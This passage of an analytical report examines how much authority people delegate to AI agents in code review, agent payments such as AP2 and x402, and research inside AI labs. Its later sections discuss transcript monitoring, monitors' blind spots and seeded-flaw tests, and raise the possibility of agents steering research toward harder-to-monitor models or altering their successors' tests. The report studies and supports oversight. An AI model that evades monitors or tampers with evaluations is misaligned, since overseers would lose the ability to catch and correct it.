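| Agarwal and colleagues: no human review at all, project average | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: no human review at all, all projects pooled, February 2026 | 12% | 14% |

By most of these measures, agents' code gets less independent review than human code, but a substantial share of human code is also merged without it. If a team merges 75% of its agents' changes without review by a second person, and has always merged 52% of its human-written changes that way, adopting agents accounts for 23 of those 75 percentage points.

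Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to improve performance, compared agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories. Developers merged 61% of people's pull requests that no other person had approved, but only 12% of agents'. They merged about 95% of both once another person had approved.

In the repository of Airbyte, a data-integration tool, other people approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests. Of the remaining 145, 136 were merged by the people who opened them. Only 8 of the agents' 97 unapproved pull requests were merged. Airbyte's developers evidently trusted their colleagues more than the agents, which were mostly Devin. But they might have given the same agent that trust if it had worked through a colleague's account.

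### One reviewer, or an AI one

When people do review agents' work, they often do it alone. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) studied 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 popular repositories from May to July 2025, and sorted them by how many people reviewed the code and how many edited it. Most often, one person did both. This was the case for 78.9% of the pull requests, according to *The Single-Human Oversight Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about the research. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the code and nobody edited it.

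All five arrangements that Raida and Hou define include at least one reviewer, so their percentages can't show how many pull requests had no reviewer. They show how rarely a second person was involved. The typical repository had only one or two agent pull requests in three months, so many teams had little reason to organize a more elaborate review process.

Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), that developers merged pull requests at about the same rate with one reviewer (81.2%) as with several people (80.3%). But single reviewers mostly handled new features, while groups mostly handled fixes. The data also don't show whether anyone later had to undo the merged code.

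AI reviewers can do some of the reviewing that humans don't. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as the projects moved from human to AI review. Reviews started by an AI agent or involving several agents led to faster decisions in many projects. But no combination of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality.

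Zhong and colleagues measured quality by counting warning signs, such as very large changes or missing explanations. One sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A bot that reviews everything will always trigger this sign, even if its comments are excellent, so part of the apparent harm comes from how the sign is defined. Their sample also can't show how often people merge code without looking at it, because it includes only pull requests that received some review. Even the "lack of review" warning doesn't identify these cases, since a review by an AI is enough to avoid it.

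### Hobby projects and company code

A developer who works alone has no colleague to review the code, so a self-merged pull request in a hobby project is weak evidence of how cautious the developer is. Including such projects lowers review rates considerably. In Amplifying's July–August sample, people other than the author reviewed 71% of Cursor's pull requests in the more established repositories, but only 40% across all repositories. For Devin, the figures were 32% and 13%. Even the more established repositories are a poor substitute for company code, because one person can create an organization on GitHub.

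*Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found that a large share of newly created GitHub projects were built almost entirely by agents. Those projects may never have many users, so it matters more whether companies with customers and several engineers also merge agents' code without reading it.

In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months of the order, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. The same reviewers had more code to review, as the bottleneck argument predicts, but the doubled load also means that people hadn't simply stopped reviewing.

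In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites a finding by the analytics company Faros that merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani thinks this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to drop the check. The figure is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% of merges or from 40% to 53%. Osmani cautions that Faros sells products to the teams it studies.

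Larger changes also make careful reading less likely. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, Brodzinski found that the median at one company grew from 66 to 210 lines, just over the 200-line limit that a study by SmartBear and Cisco recommends. A company could keep reviewing every pull request but read each line less closely.

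Many teams also merge over an AI reviewer's objections. Of the merged pull requests in which Kodus's tool had flagged a problem, 72% were merged with at least one flag still open (58% for AI-written code and 74% for human-written code). Some flags were false alarms, and others concerned risks the team had accepted. Requiring AI review doesn't necessarily give the AI power to stop a merge.

### Is the AI-written code worse?

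Skipping review matters less if the code is good, and Danjou's data from Mergify suggest that code labeled as AI-assisted can do well. Mergify's tool takes changes that a team has already approved and tests each against the latest version of the project before merging it. A change that passed its own tests can still fail this one because it conflicts with somebody else's change. Across 153,000 merges by about 160 teams, AI-assisted changes failed this test in 1.9% of cases, compared with 4.4% for the rest.

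Size doesn't explain the difference, since the AI-assisted changes were larger on average (137 lines, compared with 84). A few unusual projects don't explain it either, since the AI-assisted changes did better in 21 of the 27 repositories where the rates differed. That result would be very unlikely if both kinds of change were equally likely to fail.

Danjou's conclusion that teams should stop reviewing AI-assisted code more strictly than other code goes further than the data support. Every change in the comparison had already been approved, so stricter review may be one reason the AI-assisted ones did well. Teams that keep the AI label may also be more careful, as Danjou acknowledges. A merge queue catches only what the tests can detect, so a change that charges customers the wrong amount could pass if no test covers it.

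Kodus draws the opposite conclusion, that AI "writes 1.6× more bugs than humans". Its AI review tool raised about 2.0 findings per AI-assisted pull request and 1.3 per human one. But those findings include violations of a team's own style rules. Counting only bugs, the tool raised about 1.3 times as many per AI-assisted pull request as per human one. The findings are also unconfirmed, and developers acted on only a third of them.

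The AI-assisted pull requests were also much longer, with a median of 275 lines against 107. Dividing the average number of findings by the median length gives about 7 findings per 1,000 lines for AI-assisted code and 12 for human code. A reviewer should expect to find more problems in an AI-assisted pull request than in a human one, but this crude calculation suggests that a company might expect fewer problems in AI-assisted code than in the same amount of human code.

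Rejection rates are also a poor measure of quality. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and found clear technical failures in only 36%. Others were duplicates, outdated or inactive, and a third had no visible reason for rejection.

### Merging a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner replaced almost all of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with AI-written code that no person could have read in the time available. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Before the rewrite, it consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once under his supervision, and the port took 11 days from start to merge.

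The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. An engineer who carefully reads 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need about 2,000 hours, or 252 working days, to read the new code. Reading the old code for comparison would take another 134 days. To read the new lines alone in 11 days, someone would have to read slightly more than one line per second, 24 hours a day.

Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's large existing test suite was written in a third language, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. The suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks on one operating system. Sumner merged the port only after it passed the suite on all six platforms, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

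AI did most of the code review. At least two other copies of Claude were told to find faults in each change, and they saw only the edited code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. They caught errors that would have corrupted memory. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were finding real discrepancies, read the rules for translating the code, and compared a lot of the old and new code by hand. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing each instance.

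By July 8, the team had fixed all 19 known regressions from the port (features that had worked before it and no longer did). One came from a placeholder that cut the number of file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. A comment in the code said the placeholder was temporary. A person reading that line would have had a good chance of noticing the comment, but the placeholder got past the tests and the AI reviewers.

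Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and so had an interest in the port looking successful. But Claude Code has run on the new code since June, and Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside a copy of Claude Code. Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one. The code was also merged before the general release, which gave the team time to find problems while fewer people depended on it.

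Whether this was a self-merge or a merge reviewed by a person depends on whether Sumner or Claude counts as the port's author. Neither label shows how much the decision depended on the test suite, which people had built over years. They also knew what the finished program should do, which is rarely true of a new feature.

Other teams may also be giving agents control over the tests. Agarwal and colleagues found that in projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A team that trusts its tests instead of reading the code has good reason to read changes to the tests first, though these changes may look low-risk because they don't affect what users see.

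## How much money can agents spend without asking?

To get money back after an agent's purchase, a team needs a seller or a bank to cooperate, and either may refuse. By contrast, the team can usually reverse a merge of an agent's code by itself.

News reports use "agentic commerce" for several different things. An agent might recommend running shoes for someone to buy, or put a pair in an online basket for the person to confirm. In both cases, the person decides whether to spend the money. They delegate spending authority if they tell the agent to buy a certain pair once the price falls below $100. They delegate much more if they give the agent money to spend or trade at its own discretion, as users may have done with the cryptocurrency-trading agents in Anthropic's data.

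PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, saw people adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payments. A survey of how many people shop with AI would therefore mostly count purchases that a person still makes or confirms.

### How a signed mandate records consent

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in September 2025. In April 2026, it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. AP2 records consent in digitally signed documents called mandates, according to its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the payment.

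AP2's *Flow Examples* describes what happens when the buyer is present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that basket.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's wallet app, displays both mandates. No language model may run this screen, which makes it harder for a misbehaving agent to mislead the user.
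4. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the basket and takes the payment.

The user approves the exact purchase, so the agent has no authority to spend.

A buyer who will be absent approves a set of limits instead of a specific basket. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user authorizes one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop, for up to $200, within the next hour. The trusted surface signs these limits as "open" mandates. When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, it fills in "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the wallet provider must then check that the order is within the user's limits, using ordinary software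 and not a language model. If the merchant can't tell whether the order fits, it can bring the user back to confirm it.

AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to run the trusted surface and sign the limits with its own key, instead of the user's, once the user has consented. The merchant then has to trust the company's claim that the user consented. Even a user's own signature, like a click on a permission prompt, doesn't prove that they read what they approved, and one careless approval of an open mandate could cover many purchases.

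### Limits, expiry and cancellation

An agent with a mandate for one pair of sneakers has very little discretion, but a mandate can be much broader. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets users limit the amount of each payment, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, and which sellers, cards and dates are allowed. These limits are all optional, so a mandate can have no maximum amount. AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but it doesn't require an expiry date.

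Visa sets stricter minimum requirements for Visa Intelligent Commerce, its system for letting agents pay by card. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires every mandate to include an expiry time and a maximum amount, called a "decline threshold".

| | AP2 | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | Optional | Required |
| Expiry | Recommended | Required |
| Cancellation | The agent's app should let users manage mandates, but AP2 defines no procedure for revoking one | The agent's software sends Visa a cancellation request |
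| Who makes the final choice | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The customer, in the flow that the guide documents |

A required limit can still be high. One sample request in Visa's guide has a $10,000 threshold and weekly payments. If the threshold covers the total, the agent can spend $10,000. If it applies to each payment, a similar mandate lasting a year would allow $520,000.

In both systems, a user who wants to withdraw permission depends partly on the agent's provider. Under Visa's guide, the agent's software sends the cancellation, and under AP2, it is up to the provider to offer a way to manage mandates. This is a good reason to keep mandates short-lived, since they expire even if the provider does nothing.

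A spending limit also works only if somebody tracks the total spent. Under AP2, the agent must not sign a second order under the same mandate unless the first has been rejected. Wallet providers and payment networks may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If an agent broke the rule and nobody else caught it, the user with the $200 sneaker mandate could pay for several $199 pairs. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits to contain the damage. Leaving part of the enforcement to the agent's own software is therefore a weakness.

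In the flow that Visa's guide documents, the customer authenticates the request, then chooses a product from the agent's list, then chooses a card, even though the guide's example of a request, "Find and purchase all of these supplies", sounds fully delegated. A count of all payments made through Visa Intelligent Commerce would therefore include purchases in which the customer made the final choice. Customers can also require the agent to get approval above a certain amount or to pause before buying from an unfamiliar seller, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

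### No reliable count of unconfirmed card purchases

No reliable figure exists for the number or value of purchases that agents made in 2026 without a person confirming them. The card networks know the most, but their public statements are vague. After Visa's October earnings call, Hobart-Williams reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) that AI-driven commerce remained low, though purchases between businesses showed promise. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). The number of partners doesn't show how much their agents buy, and some of those agents may only fill baskets without completing purchases.

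Visa could publish better figures. It issues agent-specific tokens, which stand in for the customer's card number, so it should be able to separate agents' payments from other payments. Under AP2, the user signs the final order when present and the agent signs it when the user is absent, so wallet providers could go further and count the two kinds of order separately.

### Payments between machines

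The data are much better for payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that track an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The most widely used protocol is x402. When a program requests paid data or computing from a website, the site replies with a price. The program signs a payment, and a company called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee. Blockchain records are public, so anyone can count these payments.

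Asking a person to confirm each small payment would often make no sense. CryptoSlate estimates that a confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents of a person's time at $25 an hour, or roughly 4 to 14 seconds. For a one-cent request for data, the confirmation would cost three to ten times as much as the data. The argument that human approval is a bottleneck is strongest here, but these are payments where very little money is at stake.

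In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced the money and classed a payment as fictitious if the payer and recipient were the same wallet, or if the money only circulated within a closed group of wallets. They classed it as internal if the two wallets appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded both. An internal payment may be a wallet company's own bookkeeping rather than a fake, but it doesn't show that an agent bought something from an independent seller.

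| x402 payments on Base | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Not shown to be fictitious | 107.7 million | $20.3 million |
| Neither fictitious nor internal | 20.5 million | – |
| Shown to reach a service the researchers could name | – | $187,861 |

The value of independent purchases is therefore somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is probably much too low, because it leaves out every seller that the researchers couldn't identify. But most of the sellers they could identify had earned little. More than 25,000 advertised services led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

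The number of payments is especially easy to inflate. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in transaction fees, which the facilitators would pay.

Removing artificial payments also shrinks other estimates considerably. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* gives three figures for the same 30 days: a widely reported total of $24 million, about $3 million in the raw blockchain data, and about $1.6 million after removing wash trades, in which people in effect pay themselves.

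Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research that Visa paid for, reports that x402 handled $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions from May 2025 to April 2026, excluding identified wash and test activity. It also reports that the newer Machine Payments Protocol handled about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks. These totals give average payments of about 14 cents and 22 cents, although Visa describes both averages as a fraction of a cent. Visa's count of x402 transactions is more than five times the number that Ling and colleagues found to be neither fictitious nor internal. Visa includes other blockchains and a longer period, but its filter probably also keeps many payments between linked wallets.

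The data may be improving, but the trend is uncertain. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, cites an estimate by the data company Artemis that artificial activity fell from around 90% of transactions to the 20% range in roughly the first 250 days of x402. Forkast, however, cites an Artemis figure of about half.

A genuine payment may not involve an AI agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other transfer that its owner authorized in the same way. Ling and colleagues counted only payments that known facilitators submitted. Without that filter, the count would have been only 2.6% higher, but the total value would have been over 17 times higher, at $772 million. Even with the filter, the records don't show whether an AI model or an ordinary script decided to pay, or whether a person approved.

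TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying*, which covers only the merchants the firm could identify, found that much of the payment volume in late 2025 was speculation, including payments consistent with the creation of meme tokens. In the first half of 2026, most of the volume went to a single payment contract. Neither pattern is good evidence that agents were routinely buying the data and computing they needed.

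### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

If an agent places a $250 order under the $200 sneaker mandate, the signed records show that the merchant or the wallet provider should have rejected it. If the agent orders the right sneakers for $199 but the user had hoped for a different color, the user's mandate is evidence against them, so they may have to rely on the shop's return policy.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an order is within the limits but an attacker has influenced the agent. Visa writes that it isn't obvious whether the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible for such a purchase, and that clear legal precedents may not exist yet. AP2's mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves the resolution procedure to others and doesn't specify who bears the loss.

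Cards offer more protection than stablecoins. A Visa executive told PYMNTS that customers keep all their card's protections when an agent pays with it. Any loss the customer doesn't bear falls on a merchant or a bank. According to Visa's guide, payments authenticated with its passkey service can qualify for a "liability shift", which normally moves fraud losses from the merchant to the bank that issued the card. This helps determine who pays if a thief uses the card, but not if the agent misunderstood its instructions. Visa says there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong in a long chain of agents paying other agents.

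Unclear liability may hold back delegation more in payments than in coding. A software company can decide alone to stop reviewing its agents' code, and it benefits from the time saved. An agent's purchase needs a merchant, a bank and usually a card network to accept it, and any of them can refuse if they expect to bear the loss. Banks also use software to block suspicious payments, and an agent can look very similar to a fraudster's bot. Visa therefore requires agents' providers to register and pass certification before they handle live payments.

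US banking regulators left agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The paper argues that agents are spreading through finance more slowly than their capabilities warrant, partly because regulators and others can't easily assess them. A Mastercard executive made a similar point about shopping, according to PYMNTS's *Why Building AI Agents Is No Longer the Hardest Part* (2026), which says AI's ability to shop is improving faster than commerce is adapting to let it buy. Mastercard sells payment infrastructure, so it has a reason to see infrastructure as the obstacle.

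Strong customer protection could also speed up delegation, as guarantees did for online shopping, because people may let agents buy more freely if somebody else pays for the agents' mistakes. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, predicts that customers won't hand over unrestricted purchasing authority all at once and will need to gain confidence through use. His prediction is consistent with the gradual handover described in the normal-technology thesis, but it is a forecast from a company with a product to sell rather than data on what customers did.

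### Better measures of spending authority

The number of payments and their total value can move in opposite directions. CryptoSlate reports that the value of x402 payments, excluding artificial ones, fell 77% from a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025, while the number of transactions had rebounded to 2.89 million by May 2026. Neither trend shows whether people gave agents more authority. Suppose a company's agents buy data for one cent per request without asking, and order supplies at $100 each, some of which an employee confirms. If the agents buy more data and order fewer supplies, the number of payments can rise while their total value falls, even though the company hasn't changed what agents can buy without asking.

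| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Data payments of $0.01 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Supply orders of $100 | 90 | 40 |
| Supply orders that nobody confirmed | 10 | 40 |
| **Total number of payments** | 10,090 | 50,040 |
| **Total value** | $9,100 | $4,500 |
| **Value that nobody confirmed** | $1,100 | $4,500 |

The company's agents now spend four times as much without asking, because employees have stopped confirming the supply orders. The number of payments has risen nearly fivefold, while their total value has fallen by half, so the total value alone could suggest that the company had become more cautious. The value of unconfirmed payments is the best of the three measures for tracking delegated authority.

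Actual spending doesn't measure authority that agents have but haven't used. If a user gives an agent a $1,000 budget and it spends $40, the user has delegated authority over $1,000. Wallet providers could report the total that agents are still allowed to spend under active mandates, along with the size and duration of a typical mandate and of the largest ones. They would need to check the units, since AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents but gives a sample budget of "1000.00", apparently in dollars. They would also need to count mandates with no maximum separately, because counting them as zero would hide the broadest permissions.

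Dispute rates would help show whether agents had earned this authority, but very small payments can distort them. If the company disputes four of its 40 supply orders in June, it disputes 10% of its orders but only 0.008% of its payments, because nobody disputes a one-cent charge. Measuring dispute rates by value, or separately for small and large payments, avoids this problem. Rates for recent months will also be too low, since customers may take weeks to notice a mistake and complain.

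The share of spending that sellers or banks later reverse includes refunds and returns, so it covers mistakes that never become formal disputes. It also covers returns that aren't mistakes, such as shoes that didn't fit. Comparing agents' unconfirmed purchases with similar purchases that people confirmed would show how many reversals the agents likely caused. For stablecoin payments, a low reversal rate may mean only that the buyer had no way to get the money back.

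## Who checks the agents inside the companies that build them?

An AI company can let agents work on its next model without anyone else's consent, whereas an agent that buys sneakers needs a merchant and a bank to accept its order. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Mistakes in that work could affect the models that other people later use.

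In a November 2026 paper, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use "Handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents, which is complete when no person is involved. They divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing research code and filtering training data. Review means checking the work agents do and monitoring agents for harmful behavior. Decision-making means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorizing major steps such as releasing a model.

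They argue that review and decision-making now matter more than the share of code that AI writes. That share is already near its maximum, and it is the same whether people read all of the code or none of it. An agent with authority over decisions could also do more damage than one that only writes code, for example by steering research toward models that are harder to monitor.

Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument. In January, it announced a team to build safety products, starting with tools for monitoring agents (Apollo Research, 2026), and AI companies will want these tools more if they think their current checks are inadequate. But most of the paper's figures come from the AI companies themselves.

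### What people at AI companies still do

Agents already do most of the execution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By November, Anthropic put the share above 90%. OpenAI reports that its research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

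At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the estimate shows how much an AI reviewer can add to people's checks, but not how many more bugs would get through if people stopped checking.

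People have kept the most control over decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the overall direction of research, and senior staff or safety committees still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

Whether people or agents set a project's direction can depend on how "direction-setting" is defined. In April, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic says direction-setting was the only meaningful human role. Pistillo and colleagues count choosing experiments as part of direction-setting, so by their definition the agents did some of it too.

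Anthropic has also tested whether Claude would make better research decisions than its staff. It took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful path and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher's next step was good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers were on an unhelpful path at least 68% of the time. This is weak support for letting Claude choose every next step.

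### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. The term "leads" comes from a scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5, that researchers at Epoch AI proposed in June. The table shows the most relevant levels.

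| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Agents do most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results |
| AL5 | AI works with full autonomy |

Anthropic says that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and that none of the work it measured is fully autonomous. If 26% is at AL4, at least 64% must be at AL3.

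In their executive summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. The definition of AL4 doesn't support this, because people still approve the results, and they later write that people control the major go/no-go decisions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, similarly describes "AI leads" as a stage at which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. But an agent can lead a task at AL4 after a person has chosen that direction.

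The rise from under 1% to 26% suggests that staff are leaving more of the smaller decisions within each task to Claude. Those decisions can matter too, such as the rule for which customers to delete in the online shop example. But a scale with a few broad levels can exaggerate a change. Suppose an engineer used to give Claude a task in three parts and now gives it the whole task at once. The work may move from AL3 to AL4 even if the engineer checks the final code just as carefully.

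An overall share can also fail to show that agents lead every step of some projects. Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks. The agents might lead two or three tasks in every project, or all the tasks in two projects and six in a third. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and identify any line of research in which agents lead every task.

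### Do people review less than 0.01% of agents' work?

Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity inside AI companies. For Anthropic, they estimate the share from three figures about transcripts, the records of what agents did:

- AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful.
- They flag one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.
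- People review about 50 transcripts a week, after AI has filtered and summarized the flagged ones.

Fifty out of 50 million is 0.0001%, and 50 out of 100 million is half that, so the estimate for Anthropic is at least 100 times lower than the paper's headline figure. That figure is an upper limit, and it is higher because OpenAI's reports imply that 0.001–0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts were escalated for review.

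These percentages count only safety reviews, in which someone examines a transcript for harmful behavior. An engineer who reads Claude's code, asks for changes and approves the result doesn't add to the 50. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of pull requests separately from transcript monitoring. The share of agents' work that people read must be much higher than 0.0001%, but the companies' figures don't show how much higher.

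There is some evidence that people at Anthropic still read a lot of agents' work. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, so people must still be doing it. The company also reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, though some of those users may have been asleep or busy elsewhere. Without the waiting, and with no added work, each session would finish in a fifth of the time, so human input is also a bottleneck and people must still be providing it.

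The share also depends on how much work one transcript contains. If the 30,000 agents had produced all 50 to 100 million transcripts, each agent would have finished one every three to six minutes. The two figures may cover different agents, but this suggests that many transcripts record short pieces of work. Combining the transcripts from each task would make the share look larger, even if people read the same material.

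People reading only a small share of transcripts doesn't prove that safety review is poor. If only ten of 100 million transcripts contained serious misconduct, and all ten were among the 50 that people read, the reviewers would have a good chance of catching them. The greater concern is that AI chooses which transcripts people read. If the monitors miss a dangerous transcript, or the filter discards it, the safety reviewers never see it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

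Anthropic takes fewer corrections by staff as evidence that Claude's code works, but they could also mean that people check less. Less careful checking could also raise Claude's reported success rate, because an AI judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. That rate reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026.

### Would anyone catch a serious problem?

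Pistillo and colleagues propose seeded-flaw tests, which would plant flaws, such as code changes containing a backdoor, across all the agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and human reviewers. Regulators in other fields already require similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray feeds that its screeners watch, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results are known to the assessors but not to the laboratory.

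Apollo has tested the AI reviewers in Claude Code and Codex in this way, but no AI company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its monitors flag. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human reviews. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a company shouldn't assume that its safety reviewers will catch most problems.

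Whoever runs the test also has to define carefully what counts as catching a flaw. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, the automated filter sends 60 of those to people, and the people recognize 30 as serious. Read literally, the proposed measure would give a miss rate of 10%, because only ten flaws got past both the monitors and the people. But nobody would act on 70 of the 100 flaws. Reporting how many flaws were flagged, sent to people, and recognized as serious would show where the checks fail.

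The second proposed measure is the time between an agent's action and an adequate response by a person. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, an AI monitor flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. The response took up to two hours and 48 minutes in total, nearly 90% of it after the person began the review. A faster monitor would have saved 15 minutes at most. If the agent made one tool call every ten seconds, it could have made 900 calls between the start of the review and the end of the run.

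Human review may come long after an agent has finished its task. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, or within a few days early in a model's deployment.

The average time covers only problems that a monitor has flagged, so a company could report a short average because its monitors miss the difficult cases. The measure is therefore useful only alongside results from tests with planted flaws.

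Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that governments could use review time to tell when reviewers are overwhelmed. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags, which would take people about 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. But that would add only 5% to the 100,000 flags Anthropic already gets each week. If the automated filter kept passing on one flag in 2,000, people would receive two or three extra cases. A backlog would build up only if many more flags needed human review, and the company could assign more people in an emergency. Because the filter could hide a surge from reviewers, Pistillo and colleagues sensibly propose separately reporting the flags that AI resolves without a person.

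### What agents may decide for themselves

Pistillo and colleagues would measure agents' authority over research by how much computing power they can assign to experiments without approval. Like a shopping agent's spending limit, this reflects how much agents may use rather than how much they have used. An agent allowed to use eight chips for an hour can test a small idea, while one allowed to use thousands for a month could train a substantial model.

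A limit on each agent isn't enough if agents can work together. If 1,000 agents can each use eight chips and coordinate their work, they can use 8,000 chips on one project. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the measure to cover groups of agents. They would also record access to training runs and to the tests used to evaluate models. An agent that can alter the tests for its successor could do serious harm with very little computing power.

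They want companies to publish a list of which of the most consequential decisions only people may make. The list could include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside the company, weakening the monitoring of agents and shutting agents down. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones.

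A list shows which decisions a company intends to keep for people, but those people might still approve whatever agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving the decision-makers flawed proposals and measuring how many they reject. This would be harder than testing code reviewers, because executives may notice an unusual proposal and a company makes few decisions of this size. If executives rejected four of five flawed proposals, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. If they approved one, the company would also have to withdraw it before anyone acted on it.

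The last measure is a description of every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. It would show whether the limits work in practice, but only if the company notices when an agent breaks them.

### Human oversight can grow and still fall behind

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) had already proposed a broader set of measures. It focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's agents produce work that needs 1,000 hours of careful checking a month, and people spend 400 hours checking it. A year later, the work needs 3,000 hours a month and gets 800. Human oversight has doubled, but the gap has grown from 600 hours to 2,200.

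Several of their measures resemble Apollo's:

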